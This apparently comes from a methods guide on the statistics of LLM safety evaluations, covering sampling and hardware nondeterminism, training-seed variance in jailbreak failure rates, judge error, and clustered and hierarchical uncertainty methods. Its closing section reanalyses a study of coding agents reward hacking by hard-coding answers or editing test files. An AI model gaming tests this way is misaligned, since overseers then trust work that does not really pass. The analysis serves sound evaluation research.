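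| Only the computing conditions, at temperature zero | The model and prompt, with no random choice of words | Whether someone else could reproduce the result |
| The post-training seed, such as the order of the training examples | The base model and all training data | How much the failure rate would change if the developer repeated the post-training |
| The pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text | The training data and method | How much it would change if the developer rebuilt the model from scratch |

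The second row may be surprising, because at a temperature of zero a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always produce the same response. But computers round sums, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests the chip processes in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

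*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't make outputs repeatable, because the seed controls only the random choice of words. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures the resulting variation by running the same test under 12 runtime configurations and taking the standard deviation of the accuracy.

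*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Firm refusals should therefore be easier to reproduce than borderline ones. Repeats at temperature zero are still not random draws from the model's possible responses. A model could refuse a prompt all ten times at temperature zero but comply in 30% of its responses at temperature 1.

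### Label changes on 876 harmful prompts

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds per temperature, giving 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

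Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across their 20 responses. These figures combine the effects of temperature and seed. With temperature fixed, the label changed across five seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. The results also depend on using three labels. The average share of prompts with a label change falls from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial compliance is counted as refusal.

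The share of prompts that get different labels across responses grows with the number of responses, so it is not a variance component. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of showing both outcomes in 20 responses, but a 23% chance in five. Studies with different numbers of responses per prompt can't be compared on this measure.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, based on how often a small sample has the same majority label as the full set of responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test, because a prompt that gets full compliance 40% of the time would still be labeled a refusal, both in the full set and in most samples of three.

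Part of the variation at temperature zero came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses, character for character, to only 154 of the prompts. The judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets, so at least 9 of this model's 81 label changes at temperature zero came from the judge alone. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

A mixed model would count this judge noise as sampling variance, because the judge labeled each response only once. Evaluators can separate the two by having the judge label some responses several times.

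### Temperature as a fixed condition

Messing argues that Larsen's four temperatures should not be treated like prompts, as a random effect, and compares temperature to a dose. Researchers choose doses on purpose and want to know what each one does. The temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 are not a random sample from any population, and an average over them describes a mixture that no user encounters.

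Temperature also changes how much responses vary, which a random intercept would miss because it only moves the failure rate up or down. In Larsen's data, an average of 97.7% of a prompt's five responses had its most common label at temperature zero, compared with 94.2% at 1.0. Full compliance was least common at 1.0 (3.0%), perhaps because very random responses are less coherent. It is therefore also doubtful to assume that temperature has a linear effect.

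It's safer to estimate a separate rate for each temperature. Random effects can still account for differences in how individual prompts react to temperature. With temperature stored as a category, the lme4 formula for the running example would be `y ~ temperature + (1 | family) + (1 | family:prompt) + (1 | family:prompt:temperature)`. If the evaluators care about only one temperature, such as the product's default, they can run the whole test at that setting and leave temperature out of the formula.

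### Training the same model again

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how training seeds affect safety behavior. They started from a public collection of 75 base models, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (selections of pretraining text). They gave each base model the same post-training with two seeds, which made 150 models of one billion parameters. They then drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and counted a response as a failure if the judge did not classify it as a refusal.

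The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' overall failure rates (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are wide, and the shares changed to 23%, 49% and 28% with a different judge, so the data don't establish which source is largest.

The standard deviations, in percentage points, show what this means for someone who tests a single checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model:

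| Source of variation in the overall failure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 points |
| Sampling, with 20 responses per prompt | 0.15 points |

If a researcher uses one checkpoint to estimate the average failure rate for its data recipe, the standard error is √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. Chang and colleagues get 3.44 from unrounded figures, with an interval from 2.96 to 3.88. The set of harmful prompts is fixed, so the standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing them.

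More sampling would not reduce the standard error. Each checkpoint had already given 64,240 responses, and removing all the remaining sampling noise would still leave the standard error at 3.44 to two decimals. All responses from one checkpoint share the same training runs, so the effect of those runs merges with the constant μ, just as the task effect does in the invented evaluation. Extra responses make the estimate of this model's failure rate more precise, but they don't show how much the rate would differ in another run.

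Only new training runs can provide that information. Two pretraining runs, each with its own post-training, reduce the standard error to 2.43 points, and three reduce it to 1.99. Repeating the post-training four times on one base model reduces it only to 2.93.

Retraining variance is irrelevant to a company that is about to release a checkpoint, because the company needs the failure rate of that checkpoint. But a researcher who claims that one data recipe makes models safer than another is making a claim about future training runs. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the ranking given by six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

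In the invented evaluation, the 10% failure rate has a standard error of 1.1 points for the exact 40 prompts. If the rate varied between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a claim about the training method would have a standard error of √(1.1² + 2²), or 2.3 points. Collecting ten times as many responses would lower this only to 2.0 points.

### Which prompts fail after retraining

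Two models can have the same overall failure rate and fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore also correlated the models' failure rates prompt by prompt, after correcting for sampling noise:

| What two models share | Correlation of their per-prompt failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
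| Neither | 0.779 |

The data recipe seems to substantially affect how often a model fails, but sharing a recipe adds little to the agreement between models about which prompts cause failures. Most of the drop in correlation comes from the new pretraining run. A mixed model of several training runs therefore needs a run term that raises or lowers the failure rate on all prompts, and a run-by-prompt interaction that makes a particular run more or less likely to fail on particular prompts.

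This matters when developers retrain a model and check whether old jailbreaks still work. Of the prompts on which one model failed at least 90% of the time, only 60.9% did the same to a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe, compared with 75.0% when only the post-training seed changed. Some of these changes are sampling noise near the 90% line, and very few prompts went from a failure rate of at least 90% to one of at most 10%. Even so, suppose a developer changes the safety data, starts again from a new pretraining run and finds that a third of the old jailbreaks have become less reliable. The developer can't credit the new data, because retraining on the old data might have had the same effect.

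Pretraining again with the same seed does not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. Across the three runs, the per-prompt correlation averaged 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a base model. In a separate test, runs with identical seeds, code and settings had slightly different weights after the first training step, because the computations on the chips are not fully repeatable.

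These results may not hold for much larger models, and they assume the same post-training data. When the researchers replaced the safety examples with others, two models built on the same base model correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data can therefore affect results on individual prompts more than a new pretraining run does, although changing the post-training seed has very little effect.

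### Question variance and sampling variance in comparisons

Evaluators often want to know which of two models fails less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used the law of total variance to separate question variance from sampling variance in results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. Question variance measures how much the difference between two models' success rates varies from question to question. Sampling variance comes from the random choice of words in their responses.

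When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Wang found that sampling variance usually made up most of the rest. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points if each model answers once and the analysis ignores that the questions are shared. Pairing the results by question lowers it to 4 points, and also averaging over many responses lowers it to 1 or 2.

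The split between question variance and sampling variance depends on temperature. On another programming benchmark, question variance was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and sampling variance was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Variance components estimated from a pilot at one temperature may therefore be misleading at another.

Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't correct for clusters of related questions. But the figures published by Chang and colleagues suggest that jailbreak tests follow the same pattern. For models from their main data recipe, the variance of a single response is about 0.25, of which roughly 0.115 lies between prompts and 0.135 comes from sampling. For the difference between two models from separate pretraining runs, the prompt part is

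2 × 0.115 × (1 − 0.814) = 0.043,

while the sampling part is 2 × 0.135 = 0.27, about six times as large.

This changes how many responses an evaluator should draw. If a new prompt costs ten times as much as one round of responses, the budget rule given earlier gives about three responses per prompt for estimating one model's failure rate and about eight for comparing the two models. If new prompts cost nothing, one response per prompt is still best in both cases. But many evaluators work with a fixed benchmark, so they can add responses but not prompts.

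### One seed for every question

The variance formulas assume that random draws are independent across prompts. An evaluator can break this assumption by setting the same seed for every prompt in a pass through the test.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times at a temperature of 1. In one version every answer had its own seed, and in another all questions in a pass shared a seed. To test whether the model tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together, Ali computed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between questions, which is large when many questions are correlated. It was 2.56 with separate seeds, below the limit of 2.74 expected from noise, and 10.00 with shared seeds, against a limit of 2.69.

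The cause was how the software picks each token. It draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token for which the probability divided by that number is largest. A shared seed gives every question the same random numbers. If the number for the letter B happens to be small in one pass, it is small on every question, so the model picks B more often and does better on questions where B is correct and worse on the rest.

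These gains and losses canceled out in the total score. The number of correct answers per pass varied no more than it would with independent draws, so an evaluator looking only at the totals would have missed the changes.

A safety test might not have this protection. If the shared random numbers favor a word that usually opens a refusal, they could make refusals more likely on all prompts, and nothing would offset the change. This is a conjecture, since Ali's shared-seed run used only multiple-choice questions.

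If seeds have such an effect, they become a crossed random effect, because every prompt is run with every seed. This adds a seed term S to the statistical model and σ²(S)/R to the variance of the average, where R is the number of seeds. Adding prompts doesn't reduce σ²(S)/R. If the seed effect had a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with one shared seed would have a standard error of at least 2 points, whether it used 40 prompts or 40,000. Ten shared seeds would lower that minimum to about 0.6 points.

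Larsen used the same five seeds, 42 to 46, for all 876 prompts, so those data may contain this dependence. It would not bias the results for individual prompts, but it could make the averages over prompts less certain than they look. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving every response its own seed and recording it.

Wang notes that training seeds don't act independently on different questions, because one training run affects all of a model's answers. The 3.44 points for a single checkpoint would therefore remain no matter how many prompts were used.

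### Disagreement between judges

A judge that labels every response is also crossed with prompts. If it is too strict, that bias applies across the whole test, so collecting more responses won't average it out.

Messing measured the size of the problem on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models scored 141 responses from four language models, with several wordings of the judges' instructions and repeated calls. The largest contributions to the variance of the average safety score were:

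| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between the responses | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

The three judge-related sources add up to 73%. Repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%, so an evaluator who repeats only those calls would miss nearly all of the uncertainty. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large.

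Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ, which is the same problem as with the three harm domains. But the broad conclusion seems fairly stable, because the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn.

The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect that was common to all three judges. But Messing's results suggest that an individual judge's reaction to a wording can be large even if the general effect is small. This is compatible with the earlier finding that rewording one judge's instructions greatly changed a model's harmful-response rate, because a study with a single judge model can't separate the two effects.

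Averaging over several judges improves the estimate with fairly few extra judgments. Messing projects that three judges with three wordings each, which means nine judgments per response instead of one, would cut the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 judgments per response.

High agreement between judges can hide large differences in the failure rate. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label about 35,000 of the responses. The two judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. Because both called most responses refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

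(0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62,

where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The disagreement was concentrated where it matters most. One judge found full compliance in 5.6% of responses and the other in 8.3%, and they agreed on only 41% of the responses that at least one of them had put in this category.

### When most reported failures are false

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, since they may share a bias, so checking their accuracy requires human labels. In the jailbreak study, two authors labeled 383 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found failures in 29.7% of responses, after weighting for how the sample was drawn, while the judge reported 54.9%. The judge caught 97.7% of the real failures but also flagged about 37% of the other responses.

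A bias of this size changes the estimated failure rate much more than any of the seeds do, but it can affect comparisons less. In a separate set of 1,200 hand-labeled responses, models that shared a base model still tended to fail on the same prompts more than models from different pretraining runs did. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's.

Even a much better judge is inadequate when failures are rare. Suppose a model really fails in 1% of 10,000 responses, and the judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses:

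| | Responses | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless responses | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

The reported failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%, and about two-thirds of the reported failures are false. If a new safety method halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 2.5%, so an evaluator would see a 16% improvement instead of 50%.

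If we knew exactly how often the judge catches failures (TPR) and wrongly flags harmless responses (FPR), we could reverse the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR) = (0.0293 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 1%.

But the judge's error rates are estimates too. If people check 500 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged 10, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate would be 2% at the low end of that range and negative at the high end.

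Having people check the 293 flagged responses is more efficient. They would confirm 95 failures, so the failure rate in this test is at least 0.95%. An upper limit is harder to get, because the judge may have missed failures among the other 9,707 responses. If people checked 300 of those and found no failures, up to 1% of the 9,707 could still be failures, which would double the estimate. They would have to check about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%.

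Partial pooling does not remove judge errors, which can look like differences between prompt families. Suppose two families have the same true failure rate of 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses in one and 5% in the other, perhaps because the second covers computer security and its harmless answers contain alarming words. The reported rates would be about 1.9% and 5.9%, and the model would fit the gap as a real difference between the families. With more prompts and responses, the shrinkage factor would approach 1 and the pooled estimates would move closer to these wrong rates. Evaluators therefore need human labels from each family, or at least from each harm category, before they can interpret small differences between families.

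## Tests of hierarchical models against simpler methods

Evaluators can correct an average failure rate for judge errors, and its standard error for clustering, without a mixed model. Three simpler methods handle clustering and assume less about the data. The case for a mixed model therefore depends on what else it provides and whether its extra assumptions hold.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error measures directly how far whole groups of responses lie from the average. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended it for language-model tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. For an average failure rate, the formula is

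standard error = √(sum over groups of (failures − expected failures)²) / number of responses.

At the overall failure rate of 10%, we would expect 5 failures among the 50 responses from each family in the invented evaluation. The eight families' actual counts differ from 5 by −5, −5, −4, −3, −2, 0, 4 and 15. The squares of these differences add up to 320, so the standard error is 17.9/400, or 4.5 percentage points. The usual correction for a small number of groups multiplies the 320 by 8/7, which raises the standard error to 4.8 points. This simple calculation gives the same standard error as the linear mixed model.

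Miller describes the method as a "sliding scale". Each group counts as one observation if all its responses are the same, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one if they are unrelated.

The evaluator still has to choose the groups. Clustering by prompt instead of family gives the 3.4 points found earlier. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains the choice with a sample of 100 clusters. If the population is only those 100, clustered standard errors are much too large. If the population has 1,000 clusters and the researchers drew 100 at random, clustered standard errors are correct. Clustering by family is therefore right for a claim about new families and too cautious for a claim about these eight.

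### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The cluster bootstrap draws eight families at random from the eight in the table, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the responses from each family drawn, computes the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these failure rates form the interval.

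For the invented evaluation, this interval runs from about 3% to 20%. Unlike the Gaussian interval, it can't include negative rates. But about a third of the resamples leave out family H, which produced half of the failures, so the lower end mostly reflects resamples without that family.

A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within each group. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it is more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. The running example shows why:

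| Method | Standard error of the 10% average |
|---|---|
| All responses treated as independent | 1.5 points |
| Clustered by prompt | 3.4 points |
| Cluster bootstrap over families | 4.5 points |
| Clustered by family, corrected for few groups | 4.8 points |
| Linear mixed model | 4.8 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap over families, prompts and responses | 5.3 points |

The observed family rates already include chance variation from prompts and responses, and the hierarchical bootstrap adds it again by resampling both. With only eight families, the cluster bootstrap slightly understates the uncertainty and the hierarchical bootstrap slightly overstates it.

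Resampling at the wrong level is a bigger problem. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software, warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. Its bootstrap keeps the applications fixed and resamples the scenarios within each one, then the configurations and runs, so the result applies to new scenarios in the same applications.

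Neither bootstrap gives a useful interval for a family with no observed failures, such as family A. Every resample gives 0%, so the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an artificial individual to the data, so that some resamples include it. This amounts to a weak prior, so the analyst again has to make some of the choices that people use a bootstrap to avoid.

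### Generalized estimating equations

Clustered standard errors also work in regressions. Generalized estimating equations (GEE) fit a regression to the average failure rate under each condition, without random effects. The analyst supplies a guess about how responses in a group are correlated, such as that every pair is equally correlated. The program uses the guess to weight the data, then computes the standard errors from how much the groups vary. A bad guess makes the estimates somewhat less precise, but with many groups the standard errors remain valid.

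The odds ratio from a GEE is marginal, so it describes the change in the average rate. With a GEE, the analyst also doesn't have to choose a distribution for the random effects or approximate an integral, two steps that can change the results of a logistic mixed model considerably.

However, none of the three methods uses data from the other families to estimate each family's rate. They also don't separate the variance into components, so an evaluator can't use them to decide whether to add prompts or repeats, and they don't predict the range of rates among untested families. They also need a fair number of groups, because with eight or nine the standard errors tend to be too small and are themselves imprecise.

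The standard versions also account for only one kind of grouping. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a bootstrap that resampled 53 "runners" and then the cases within each one. The runners shared the same pool of cases, so runners and cases were crossed, and the paper acknowledges that its method corrects only for grouping by runner. A mixed model can include both groupings with one more term in its formula.

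### NIST's comparison on 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with methods that use no regression, both in simulations and on real results from 22 frontier models. The real results came from GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages).

All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but their intervals differed in width. On GPQA-Diamond, the simplest method, which treats each question's result as one observation, gave the widest intervals. Running each question several times and averaging the results made them narrower, and the logistic mixed model made them narrower still.

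A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true value as often as it should. NIST says mixed models estimate uncertainty more efficiently "when well specified", but rely on more assumptions than the other methods. With real questions, nobody knows the true population accuracy, so the width of an interval can't show whether it is correct. Simulations can test this, but a simulation that draws question difficulties from the distribution the model assumes will favor that model. Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of clustered questions had the same limitation.

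One check on real data is to fit the model to half of the questions and see how often its intervals agree with the results on the other half, allowing for sampling error in both. This would at least reveal intervals that are much too narrow, but it would not detect a benchmark whose questions differ from the population of interest.

The mixed model also showed a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that an average can't show. The tested models scored about 83% on both tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question than on the logic task, but were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly.

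These two differences are largely the same, because at an accuracy of 83% the total variance is 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14, and a larger share between questions means less variance within them. The split is useful for planning, since an evaluator would gain more from new questions on the table task and relatively more from repeats on the logic task. Two prompt families with the same failure rate could differ in the same way.

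### The first HiBayES example

The UK AI Security Institute's package for hierarchical Bayesian models comes with three worked examples, all capability tests. In the first, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (*HiBayES*, 2025) analyzed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. They report that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals, and warn that this could lead to overconfident conclusions.

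The comparison is between two different things. The hierarchical intervals are 95% intervals, while the ordinary error bars extend only one standard error on either side of the average. A 95% interval is about twice as wide as that by definition. If we use 95% intervals for both, the difference almost disappears:

| Items | Accuracy | Hierarchical 95% interval | Ordinary binomial 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
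| 1,257 coding items | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| 6,768 reasoning items | 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.85 |

The charts on the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page show the same mismatched bars. The second example, which compares two models on four benchmarks, gives the same result. Ordinary binomial intervals match the hierarchical ones to two decimals on the two benchmarks for which the paper prints intervals, which have 1,000 and 3,270 items.

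This agreement is expected, because partial pooling barely changes the estimates when each group has thousands of items. These examples therefore can't show whether hierarchical models are better than simpler methods.

The reasoning interval is probably too narrow under both methods. About half of the 6,768 items come from RACE-H, a reading test, and Miller lists RACE among the benchmarks with several questions about the same passage. The model in the first example has a level for the domain but none for the passage, so it treats all the items in a domain as independent.

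The paper also criticizes the raw overall accuracy of about 78% because the larger reasoning set dominates it. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain accuracies, but averaging them gives about 66% without any model. The choice between 78% and 66% depends on whether items or domains should count equally, and an evaluator has to decide that before choosing a method. If the target is the average over all possible domains, two domains provide very little information about it, and the width of the interval will depend mostly on the prior.

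Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between domains a surprisingly strong prior, a half-Gaussian with scale 0.1 on the log-odds scale, so they expected domains to differ by only a few percentage points. The two domains differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. With thousands of items, the data override the prior, but with 50 items in each domain, by a rough calculation, the same prior would shrink the observed gap of 37 percentage points to about 6. An evaluator who copied these settings for eight prompt families with 50 responses each could get a nearly average estimate for a dangerous family.

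### Nested intervals and equivalence

Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether two models perform equally well. If the models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If the intervals overlap partially, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models are equivalent.

The last part of this rule fails in a simple example. Suppose one model has 1,000 failures in 10,000 independent responses, for an interval from 9.4% to 10.6%, and another has 8 failures in 50, or 16%, for an interval from about 8% to 28%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the models count as equivalent under the rule, even though the second model's failure rate could easily be twice the first one's. This happens because the second model has so little data, and with even less, the models would be more likely to count as equivalent.

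The opposite mistake can happen when there is plenty of data. If two models have 1,000 and 1,010 failures in 10,000 responses each, their intervals have almost the same width and partly overlap. Under the rule, this result is inconclusive, although the data show that the two rates differ by less than one percentage point.

To test whether two models are equivalent, the evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 2 points. They then compute an interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, the models are equivalent for that purpose. The pair of models with 10,000 responses each passes this test, and the pair with 10,000 and 50 does not. A Bayesian model makes this interval easy to compute, so the error comes from the rule rather than the package.

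### Stability with less data

A hierarchical model should help most when each group has little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference between two models ran from −5.9 to about 1.0 percentage points, which included zero even though the models really differed. A hierarchical beta-binomial model reduced the influence of the small, noisy task.

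The hierarchical model also had prior information about performance on the tasks, which the bootstrap didn't use. An interval from −5.9 to 1.0 leaves open whether the models are equal. The example illustrates an advantage of hierarchical models, but one that depends on the quality of the prior information.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) made a broader comparison of simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. It applied them to question-answering benchmarks and to a benchmark for AI agents, where it also varied the amount of data.

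The two methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were the most stable. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap.

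Stability is desirable, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose a method takes a quarter of its estimate from the data and three-quarters from a fixed prior value. When the result from the data moves by 4 points, the estimate moves by only 1, so the method is four times as stable as using the data alone, even if the prior value is completely wrong. Complete pooling can also be stable without being accurate, because a family's estimate hardly changes when its own data change.

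A better test would treat the estimate from all the data as the best available answer and measure how close each method gets to it from a small subset. Repeating the analysis with wider priors would show how much of the stability comes from the priors. HiBayES's developers probably ran the comparison themselves. All its models are implemented in their package, and ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), the program of a workshop on this subject, lists all five developers as contributors. A team that knows its own method well may set it up better than the methods it is compared with.

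In the third HiBayES example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed about 11,650 attempts at 165 GAIA tasks, whose success rates formed two clusters. They found that a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial model of otherwise similar structure. This may be the result that transfers best to safety, but both models were hierarchical, so it supports choosing the distribution carefully rather than preferring hierarchical models to the bootstrap.

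### A reward-hacking test with nine problems

All of these comparisons use capability tests, mostly with success rates far from 0% and 100%. Safety failures are often much rarer, and the methods' estimates can then differ more. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gives an example from a safety evaluation, but it can't show which method is most accurate because the true effect is unknown.

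Reward hacking here means that a coding agent passes its tests illegitimately, such as by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests and ran each model five times on each problem, for 360 runs per condition. The main intervention combined a tool for reporting broken tests to a human reviewer with a written policy against hacking. Reward hacking fell from 85 runs (23.6%) to 19 (5.3%).

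The paper gives three odds ratios for this change:

| Method | Odds ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic mixed model with random intercepts for model and problem | 9.2 | The same model on the same problem |
| Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, stratified by model | 7.0 | The same model, over all nine problems |
| GEE, clustered by problem | 5.6 | The average over all models and problems |

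We can reproduce the lowest figure from the totals, since (85/275)/(19/341) = 5.55. The stratified figure combines the counts of the eight models, with each model compared only with itself. The mixed model also holds the problem constant.

Each step raises the ratio because averaging over groups with very different failure rates moves an odds ratio toward 1. The mixed model's standard deviations are 1.13 between models and 1.07 between problems. With these values, the approximation of Zeger, Liang and Albert reduces the odds ratio from 9.2 to about 6.5 when we average over problems, and to about 5.1 when we average over models as well. These are close to the reported 7.0 and 5.6, so the three methods' results are largely consistent.

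Gomez gives a similar explanation for the differences but also attributes them partly to the stratified test's assumption that a model's runs are independent. That assumption makes the test's p-value far too small but doesn't affect the ratio.

The intervals differ more than the ratios do. The mixed model's interval is 5.0 to 16.8, and the GEE's is 2.1 to 14.6, which is about 1.6 times as wide on the log scale. One likely reason is that the mixed model has random intercepts but no random slopes. It allows the rate of hacking to vary across models and problems, but assumes that the intervention multiplies the odds by the same factor for every model and problem. The GEE's standard error doesn't require that assumption for problems, but it may still be too small, because it is based on only nine groups and doesn't account for correlation between one model's runs on different problems.

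The assumption of a common factor fits the models badly:

| Models | Hacking at baseline | Hacking with the intervention | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 of 90 | 19 of 90 | 2.5 |
| The other six | 49 of 270 | 0 of 270 | Infinite |

The estimate of 9.2 fits neither group. It is finite only because the two Gemini models continued to hack, and it would have been larger with fewer models like them in the study. A random slope for each model would let the effect vary between models, but eight models are too few to estimate that variation well.

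A simpler analysis uses the drop in each model's hacking rate instead of odds ratios. The drops range from 7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 38 points for Grok 4.5, with an average of 18. If we treat the eight drops as a sample from a wider population of models, the average has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from about 9 to 28 points. This seems to be the clearest summary for judging whether the intervention would help another model on the same problems.

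Gomez says the intervention eliminated reward hacking in six models, each of which had no failures in 45 runs with the intervention. The upper bound on each model's true rate, calculated as for family A, is 6% if the runs are independent and 28% if each problem either always or never leads to hacking. Kimi K2.7 Code had hacked in only 4 of 45 runs at baseline. If the intervention had no effect, all four of those failures would have occurred in the baseline runs by chance about 6% of the time.

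Selection may also have raised the baseline. Gomez first screened 14 models and kept those that hacked in at least 4 of 45 runs. One of the eight models studied already had complete data and skipped this step. The screening and baseline rates are identical for all eight models, so the same runs were apparently used for both. A model with a true rate of 8% would pass this screen about half the time, and when it did, its observed rate would average 11%. Its rate would then appear to fall in the next condition even if its true rate had not changed.

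This can't explain the whole result, since Grok 4.5 went from 17 failures to none. But it exaggerates the effect for models near the cut-off, and a mixed model fitted only to the selected models doesn't correct it. Rerunning the baseline after the screening would correct it, and partial pooling over all 14 models would help.

The results also depend on the definition of a failure. The study counts every edit to a test file as hacking, even if the agent also submitted a correct solution, as it did in 30 of the baseline failures and 6 of those under the intervention. Without these cases, the failure rates would be 15.3% and 3.6%, and the odds ratio for the totals would be 4.8 instead of 5.6.

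Having only nine problems limits some claims more than others. Baseline hacking rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across the problems, and Gomez estimates an intraclass correlation of 0.31. With 40 runs per problem, the design effect is 13, so the 360 baseline runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The baseline rate of 23.6% therefore has a 95% interval from about 4% to 43% as an estimate for similar problems.

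The comparison between conditions is more precise because the same nine problems appear in both. It is good evidence that the intervention reduces reward hacking on these problems. It is harder to estimate how much the effect varies between problems. Even the standard deviation of the problems' log-odds, estimated at 1.07, could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.0.

The result may not extend to other defective tests, because all nine problems come from one programming competition site. Gomez calls the evidence for generalization suggestive rather than definitive. The benchmark has no other problems of this kind, so a larger study would have to find or write new ones.
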